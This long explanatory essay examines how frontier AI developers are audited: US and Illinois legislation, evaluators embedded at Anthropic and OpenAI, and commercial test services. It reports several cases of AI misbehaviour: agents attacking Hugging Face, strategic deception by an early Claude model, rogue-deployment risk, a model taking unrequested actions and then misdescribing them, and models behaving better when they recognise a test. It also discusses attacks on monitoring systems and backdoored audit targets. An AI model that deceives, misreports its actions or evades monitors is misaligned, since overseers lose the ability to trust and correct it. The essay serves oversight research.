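If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, and the order can be limited to a single use or group of customers. This is more precise than the export controls that officials used against Anthropic. But the bill doesn't require the IVO's approval before a release. A developer could launch a new model between two reports, and the IVO would have to file an extra report only if it decided that its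 earlier conclusions no longer held.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September committee session to amend it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that he wanted to add rules on containing AI models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The bill was still before Congress in late October.

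### Illinois and California

Illinois has already enacted an audit law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The audit duty covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and the threshold for a frontier model is the same as in the FRONTIER Act. Each year, these developers must hire a third party to check whether they have published a safety framework, followed it, and reported on new models, as the law requires. The auditor also examines internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

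Illinois doesn't license these auditors, but it requires them to have demonstrated competence and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The FRONTIER Act's access provision covers staff and systems as well as materials. Illinois officials can ask for the auditor's report, but the developer may redact it first to protect things like trade secrets and cybersecurity.

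An Illinois audit would therefore establish whether a company keeps its promises, but would show much less about whether those promises are adequate. Such audits may also never happen, because the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI, including this one, and the Illinois law lets developers comply by meeting equivalent federal audit rules if the state recognises them.

California regulated frontier developers earlier than Illinois but has been slower on audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that California's main law, SB 53, doesn't require the yearly independent audit that Illinois does. Neither does New York's RAISE Act. In 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a voluntary system in a separate bill, SB 813. The original bill would have had the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and let developers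 use a certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. That defence would give companies a strong reason to take part, but a careless company could also benefit greatly from a certificate issued without proper checks.

### Anthropic's draft without licences

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It too would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it of any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

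The evaluators would need no licence and could certify their own fitness. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

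Bullock's prediction seems right, and it applies beyond Anthropic's draft. Developers also pick their auditors from an unlicensed market in Illinois and for the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audits, though those auditors at least have to meet a competence requirement. Licensing doesn't remove the pressure on auditors to be lenient, because a very large developer would still choose among IVOs. But an IVO that got work by being lenient would risk its licence.

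The draft would also make a dangerous model harder to stop. Instead of issuing an order, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. Anthropic might understandably want this after the government's actions against it in June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. A hostile administration could also abuse a licensing office, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who runs it. Courts would be a reasonable protection against such abuse, but this concern doesn't explain why the evaluators should face no outside standard.

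Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on failures to contain a model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording that overrides state laws "not precise enough", and the company has promised to rewrite it.

### Too few auditors

The most practical objection is that hardly anyone can do this work yet. By the start of 2026, few evaluators had worked with more than black-box access, and Brundage and colleagues list growing quickly without losing quality among the field's most urgent problems. Their proposed independence rules would make recruitment harder, because they require a waiting period before people can move between developers and auditors, and developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best.

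The U.S. House of Representatives bill deals with this by not requiring developers to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. That is realistic, but the main requirement would never take effect if no applicant qualified or an unfriendly administration refused to approve any.

Proponents answer that the first market would be small. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a "handful" of companies. An IVO could also subcontract specialist work, such as biosecurity tests, but would remain responsible for the whole report. Brundage and colleagues favour similar partnerships, and want accreditation by speciality so that a small firm can qualify in the one area it does well. Licensed auditing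 therefore looks feasible to start, but these arrangements wouldn't supply enough people for AAL-3, where each developer needs auditors for years at a time.

The work may go to the largest accounting firms instead. The Illinois law suits them because it requires a signed report on internal controls under accepted auditing standards. An auditor can meet the technical requirement by contracting with experts in AI safety, so an accounting firm could sign the report without having that expertise itself. If a few such firms dominated, smaller evaluators would depend on them for work, and a flaw in one firm's methods would affect the audits of several developers.

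A large firm does have one advantage, which is that it can survive losing a client when a specialist with only three may not. But Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, and EY, which audited Wirecard, were both among the largest accounting firms in the world.

The FRONTIER Act would offer some protection for the licensed part of the market. The Under Secretary would examine the qualifications of the people who do the work, including subcontractors. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their independence and any barriers to entry. It could recommend changes, which Congress would have to make.

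### Auditing without a settled standard

An accountant checks a company's books against detailed rules that took decades to write. Frontier AI has no comparable rules, and in Illinois the auditor will mostly work from a framework that the developer wrote. If the developer's promises are vague, it can easily keep them and pass the audit. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks.

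IVOs would apply a broader and much harder test. A developer must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", which means a serious chance that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To apply this test, an IVO would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. It would also have to put a value on the model's benefits, which is as much a political question as a technical one. Two competent IVOs could study the same evidence and disagree completely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns of a more basic problem, that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to.

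Fathom sees the broad wording as a strength. Congress would set a single public goal, and IVOs would compete to find better ways of checking whether it is met. The Under Secretary could oversee them by setting minimum requirements for every assessment and ordering a new one to check an IVO's findings. Brundage and colleagues would go further and create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Professional standards for evaluators could also eventually fill some of the gap. None of these measures sets a limit on acceptable risk, but they would make a lenient IVO easier to identify.

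Fathom's promise that verifiers will be accountable for real-world outcomes is harder to reconcile with the bill. If a model causes a catastrophe, victims can't sue the licensed IVO that assessed it unless they prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Even then, an IVO that followed the rules is protected. Some protection makes sense, because few firms would accept work that could bankrupt them after a single disaster. But the bill leaves the possible loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless audit, and officials may not discover the carelessness until after the harm.

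## The case for research nonprofits working inside the companies

An auditor licensed under the FRONTIER Act would report on a developer about every six months. Some researchers think outsiders need to be more closely involved, working in the developer's offices while a model is still in training. They would give this job to small nonprofits, whose expert staff would have nearly the same access as employees.

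Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this case. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But a model can do harm inside the company long before then, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's autonomous systems attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo thinks outside testers could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development than they usually test.

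Outsiders with deeper access have found flaws in companies' systems. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities. Nobody with an ordinary customer account could have tested either system. But each exercise took only three weeks, so these results support giving evaluators deep access more than they support basing them inside the companies.

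Evaluators inside a company can also compare its public statements with its internal ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in that version was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible.

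### What each nonprofit specialises in

METR's main concern is loss of control over AI agents. It still tests models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, but more of its work now concerns the companies themselves. It tests their monitoring systems by attacking them, reviews Anthropic's risk reports and studies how outsiders could investigate incidents. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about the attack on Hugging Face.

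Apollo Research specialises in testing AI models for scheming. Its evaluators put a model in a situation where its goals conflict with its developer's, then watch for covert actions such as disabling oversight, copying itself elsewhere or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 entries for its work on new models since August 2024, 12 of them for OpenAI. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before. In February 2026, it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

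Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. It also builds tools for analysing long records of AI agents' actions. In August 2026 its researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Evaluators working on a developer's own systems could easily get these more cautious answers.

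### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published the results of a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR added its own tests and public sources such as system cards, then sorted the evidence into the agents' means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

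METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but they had no right to approve it, unlike in some of METR's earlier evaluations.

The report covers companies instead of single releases, and METR designed the exercise to run periodically. This suits the risk, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them robust against serious efforts to stop them. METR expected that limitation to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

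METR disclosed what it had conceded to get this access. Any company could leave without announcement until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named joined and then left. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies, and it sometimes protected its working relationships by leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its findings, but it said it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

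### Amodei's plan to verify a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much bigger job for such evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. To let outsiders check that the companies were doing so, he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying that the teams would verify safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

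Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access. Several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Verifying a slowdown would be harder than verifying that a company ran a particular test. An evaluator can count training runs and the computing power they use, but a company could hold both steady and still speed up because AI was doing more of its research. METR tried to measure that effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment drew on extensive internal evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic still had significant uncertainty.

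Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't usually make structured safety claims that someone could prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would address the first problem by having developers state specific safety claims, which embedded evaluators would try to verify or refute. The second problem would remain, since evaluators would still need tests that can refute those claims.

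### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic started to carry out its promise within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team that would assess the risks of its models and publish the results. The company reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but it can let evaluators see that information and share their conclusions.

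According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Amodei had promised evaluators access comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

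*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. This is a change from the older terms, under which Anthropic could have blocked all of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing.

Anthropic can still require redactions. Amodei's essay limits these to proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, and rules out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. METR can disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its own findings depend significantly on the missing material.

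In its assessment of 5 November, METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out.

### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

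OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named as assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI gave each assessor a topic and the access it thought the topic required, whereas Anthropic gave one team broad access.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | At first, selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
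| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected internal tests, and many transcripts |
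| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training, including misalignment | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

An assessor with a narrow topic is more likely to answer it thoroughly but less likely to come across a problem nobody thought to ask about. METR has the most freedom of the four because it can set its own priorities within the training run. The pilots are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks from early December.

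Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of its work in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

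The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's September principles for outside assessors already included time to fix problems before publication. Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. More troubling, Transluce agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models are a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. The committee will still get Transluce's full findings.

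Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

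Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She considers those conversations essential because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

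Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he concluded that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise, and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He is right about the promise, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

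### Cultural capture

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks even genuine employee-like access has a drawback. In Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

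METR was already close to the AI industry before it worked inside any of the companies. Gyges quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. He argues that under the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He also rejects the comparison with banking, because Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank supervisor who falls out with the bank still works for the regulator.

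METR's published work is the best available answer to the charge of capture, because it shows that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, the embedded team had been at Anthropic for only a few weeks, and capture of the kind Chiodo describes would take longer. METR has also admitted softening some choices in the Frontier Risk Report to protect relationships, which suggests that the pressure exists even when evaluators work outside the company.

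Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Limiting contact between evaluators and staff, the obvious precaution against the danger of friendship, would restrict that access. OpenAI's approved lists probably reduce that danger, but also much of the benefit of working inside the company. Rotating the evaluators would be a better compromise, although each new team would have to learn how the company works. OpenAI's rules also cover the disclosure of conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods.

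### Redaction

Chiodo also objects to the company's power to redact a report. If a developer reserves that right in its first proposal, he says, "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, whatever the technical justification.

Complete openness isn't realistic. A report might describe a way around a company's security, and few developers would let outsiders read their training methods if rivals could then read them too. Financial auditors also keep their clients' secrets, but they follow settled rules, so investors know what an audit opinion means. Frontier AI still lacks such rules, and Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements based on hidden evidence.

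Amodei's promise not to redact findings for being unfavourable helps less than it seems to, because a finding can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, such as how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Commercial sensitivity is also a serious problem for his plan to verify a slowdown. Rival companies would want evidence that Anthropic was slowing down, but Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence about its pace because rivals might learn from it.

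A trusted reader who sees the whole report could partly solve this. For Transluce's work, that reader is the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the OpenAI Foundation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reader would be a government official.

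## The case for commercial evaluation services run at scale

METR has six people inside Anthropic. If each developer requires that many, outside evaluators will get to know a few developers well and learn little about the rest, even as companies around the world keep releasing new models and changing old ones. Commercial evaluation services cover more models in less depth. They run the same tests on dozens of models, usually seeing only the outputs, and can repeat the tests whenever a model changes.

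### How a service tests a model

A service starts with a test suite, a fixed set of questions or scenarios with instructions for scoring the results. A good suite takes a lot of expert labour. Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026) describes a chemistry suite from the company Scale AI, for which chemists wrote 600 questions that reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked.

The service then connects its software to the model, normally through the developer's API, which lets other programs send prompts and receive answers. If the model is unreleased, the service also needs the developer's permission.

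Some suites ask each question and record the answer. Others need an attacker, either a person or another AI model, that adapts to what the tested model does. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses a model as the attacker. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a person writes a short description of a scenario, and an "auditor" model turns it into a long conversation with the tested model. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools the tested model tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.

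A "judge" model then grades the transcripts against a rubric. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios twice on each model, with a different auditor each time, producing 362 conversations per model. Three judges from three developers scored every conversation, so no company's model was the sole judge of its rivals. The last step is a private report for the client or a public ranking.

Specialist firms do more bespoke work. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, focuses on hacking. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said Irregular had tested its o3 model on evading detection, attacking a simulated network and exploiting software flaws. Gray Swan runs contests in which people compete to get past models' safeguards. This work depends on skilled people's time, so testing the tenth model costs nearly as much as testing the first.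 Artificial Analysis, by contrast, ranks models on published benchmarks alongside their price and speed. Its rankings are more useful for choosing a model to buy than for judging whether a model is safe.

### Coverage, comparison and cost

The best argument for these services is that they can test many models. Scale AI ran DualChem on more than 30. It also tested 19 models on 1,860 legal reasoning scenarios, using a benchmark it developed with a Singaporean government agency and published in November 2026 (Sehwag, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, 2026). METR's Frontier Risk Report went much deeper but covered only four companies.

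Some of the models that worry governments come from companies that will never cooperate with American evaluators. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that Chinese developers won't give the United States early access, so the country should be able to assess their models within days of release. A ready-to-run set of evaluations is well suited to meeting that deadline.

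Services can also keep their results current when a developer changes its product, because they can easily rerun a suite on the new version. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Standard tests also make it possible to compare companies, which deeper work often doesn't. METR avoided drawing attention to comparisons in its report on the four companies, whereas Anthropic's researchers could say that Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models they tested. It would take actions nobody had requested and then misdescribe them when questioned. The scores are useful mainly for comparison, because the absolute numbers depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shared the best results, so a sceptic could fairly ask for someone else to run the comparison.

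Commercial evaluators seldom publish prices, but an automated auditor can cost very little to run. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an investigator built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per investigation. At that model's launch price of $5 per million output tokens, that output costs about 13 cents. Reading text and running the model under test add to the cost, but the total is still far below the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimated for their lightest audit. That audit also includes reading company documents, which no test suite can replace.

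### Software that anyone can use

Much of the software for testing AI models is now free. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. It handles work that every evaluator would otherwise have to program, such as running tasks with many steps, connecting the model to tools, grading answers and keeping logs. By mid-2026 a companion collection held more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Other governments use Inspect, and METR built its own testing platform on it. The playbook adds guidance on tasks such as running untrusted code safely and hosting very large models.

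Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists drawbacks including less control over design decisions and a general-purpose tool that may be more complicated than Apollo needs. If everyone uses the same software, a bug in it can also affect everyone's results at once.

The same concern applies to Petri. UK AISI used an early version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later made the tool a major part of its tests of whether models will sabotage AI research. A state institute that checks Anthropic's models with a tool Anthropic designed may share some of the company's blind spots. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* explains that the company handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026 so that people would see the results as neutral. The transfer does more to reduce the appearance of bias than to fix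 the blind spots, at least until Meridian has rewritten much of the tool.

Developers can run free evaluation software such as Inspect on their own, so they have little reason to pay a commercial service except for test questions their models haven't been trained on, expertise they lack, or results that someone else will vouch for.

### What automated auditors find and miss

Researchers test automated auditors by training a model to have a secret fault and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on three such auditors in July 2025. The first found a hidden goal in 13% of attempts when working alone, and in 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. The second wrote tests for a behaviour the researchers named, and in 88% of runs its tests told models with the behaviour from models without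 it. The third held hundreds of conversations with each model and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

AuditBench is a harder and broader trial. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any of them was right.

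| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many openings that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

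The three best methods used prompts written by a second model and needed no view of the tested model's internals, which is encouraging for services that work from outside. But these methods control the format of the model's input in ways that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, so a service may still need special permission from the developer. Anthropic's 2025 experiment also suggests that outside access may not be enough, since tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the hidden goal.

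Finding one of the 14 behaviours depended heavily on the tool used. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which ordinary chat rarely exposed. When the investigator got a model to write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up that clue. Using this method, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

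Good evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. The Petri summaries of another model accurately described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but the investigator mistook that enthusiasm for flattery. Investigators that read the summaries also asked the model far fewer questions of their own.

Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. It averaged 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model with a real hidden fault. Real faults may be harder to find than those in either group, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

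The results support using these tools in an audit to generate leads that people then check, but not treating a clean report as reassurance. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would report a fault in a sound model. False alarms do happen, as models with the "honesty" changes often produced false admissions of faults.

### Limited access and tests that wear out

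Outside testers have sometimes had more access than customers. For o3, OpenAI let some of them use a version without safety training, for a little over two weeks at the longest. But it didn't let them train the model further or examine its internals, and it had the final say over what the system card included. Paid specialists therefore worked under much the same limits as METR and the state institutes, and a service testing a released model usually gets less access.

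A standard test also loses value with use. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, acknowledged in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, which means their scores rise without a matching rise in ability. Sometimes models also become too good for a test. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks were no longer informative, although the harder ones still separated models. A service therefore has to keep paying experts for new, secret questions, which is expensive even though running a test may cost very little.

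An error in a popular standard test also does more damage than one in a bespoke test, because it distorts the score of every model tested rather than spoiling a single report. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated check of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 tasks, that found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Some made a task impossible to solve, and others caused the grader to reject correct answers.

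Models can also recognise a test and behave better because of it. After Anthropic's researchers made Petri's scenarios more realistic, the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested fell by a median of 47%. But some models then overlooked the opportunities to misbehave that the researchers had hidden in the scenarios, so inattention explained part of their apparent good behaviour.

The customer's incentives also matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies selected. A developer buying a private evaluation to improve its product wants to hear about every fault, but when it buys a result to show to regulators, it wants a good score, and the vendor wants to be hired again.

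### Scale AI, Meta and the American institute

Scale AI built its business on labelling the data that developers use to train models. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (which became CAISI that June) authorised Scale as the first outside evaluator to assess models on its behalf, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported. The two would design tests together and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could voluntarily have a model tested once and, if they wished, share the results with safety institutes around the world.

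Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* compared the tests to college entrance exams and argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities. The service was attractive for small developers but provided weak oversight. The paper mentioned only tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding, which are not dangerous in themselves, and developers could keep bad results from the government.

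Scale sells training data, so it also had an interest in what the tests found. In April 2025, according to Wikipedia, it released a product that tests models for weaknesses and flags where more training data would help. This service makes sense for a developer that wants a better model, but it is an awkward one for an auditor to sell.

Two months later Meta, which develops frontier models, paid about $15 billion for 49% of Scale. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the stake carried no voting rights and that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would move to Meta to work on AI research. Within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), OpenAI said it had begun doing so before the deal, so its departure isn't clear evidence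 that Meta's rivals had stopped trusting Scale.

Despite Meta's stake in Scale, the government agreement remained in place, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute signed a similar one with Scale that October. But the American institute didn't hand its testing over to Scale. Its May 2026 agreements with developers still provided for evaluations by the government itself, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

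DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark, appeared on 28 October 2026, more than 20 months after the announcement. When Scale presented it, the company did not name any developer that had used the promised channel for sharing results with governments. Fenkell said Scale could repeat the exercise in any field officials cared about, but 20 months is a long time for a service that is marketed as fast.

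The benchmark shows what a standard test can do. Government experts chose chemistry and helped define the topics, and the questions are ones that a legitimate chemist or a poisoner might ask. Models answered about half of them correctly on average, and the best answered about 67%. With a model's help, people with a bachelor's degree in chemistry raised their scores from about 32% to 48%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. This is a useful warning about safeguards across the industry, and Scale didn't need access to anyone's weights or internal documents to find it.

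However, DualChem works only while its questions stay secret, and Scale, the company that keeps them, is 49% owned by Meta, which develops its own models. Nobody has shown that Meta has seen the questions or influenced a result, and its stake gives it no vote. A rival whose model scored badly could still reasonably suspect either. Illinois's audit law would rule Scale out as Meta's auditor, because it bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed auditor to be independent of the whole AI industry, and Scale would be unlikely to qualify because it sells training data.

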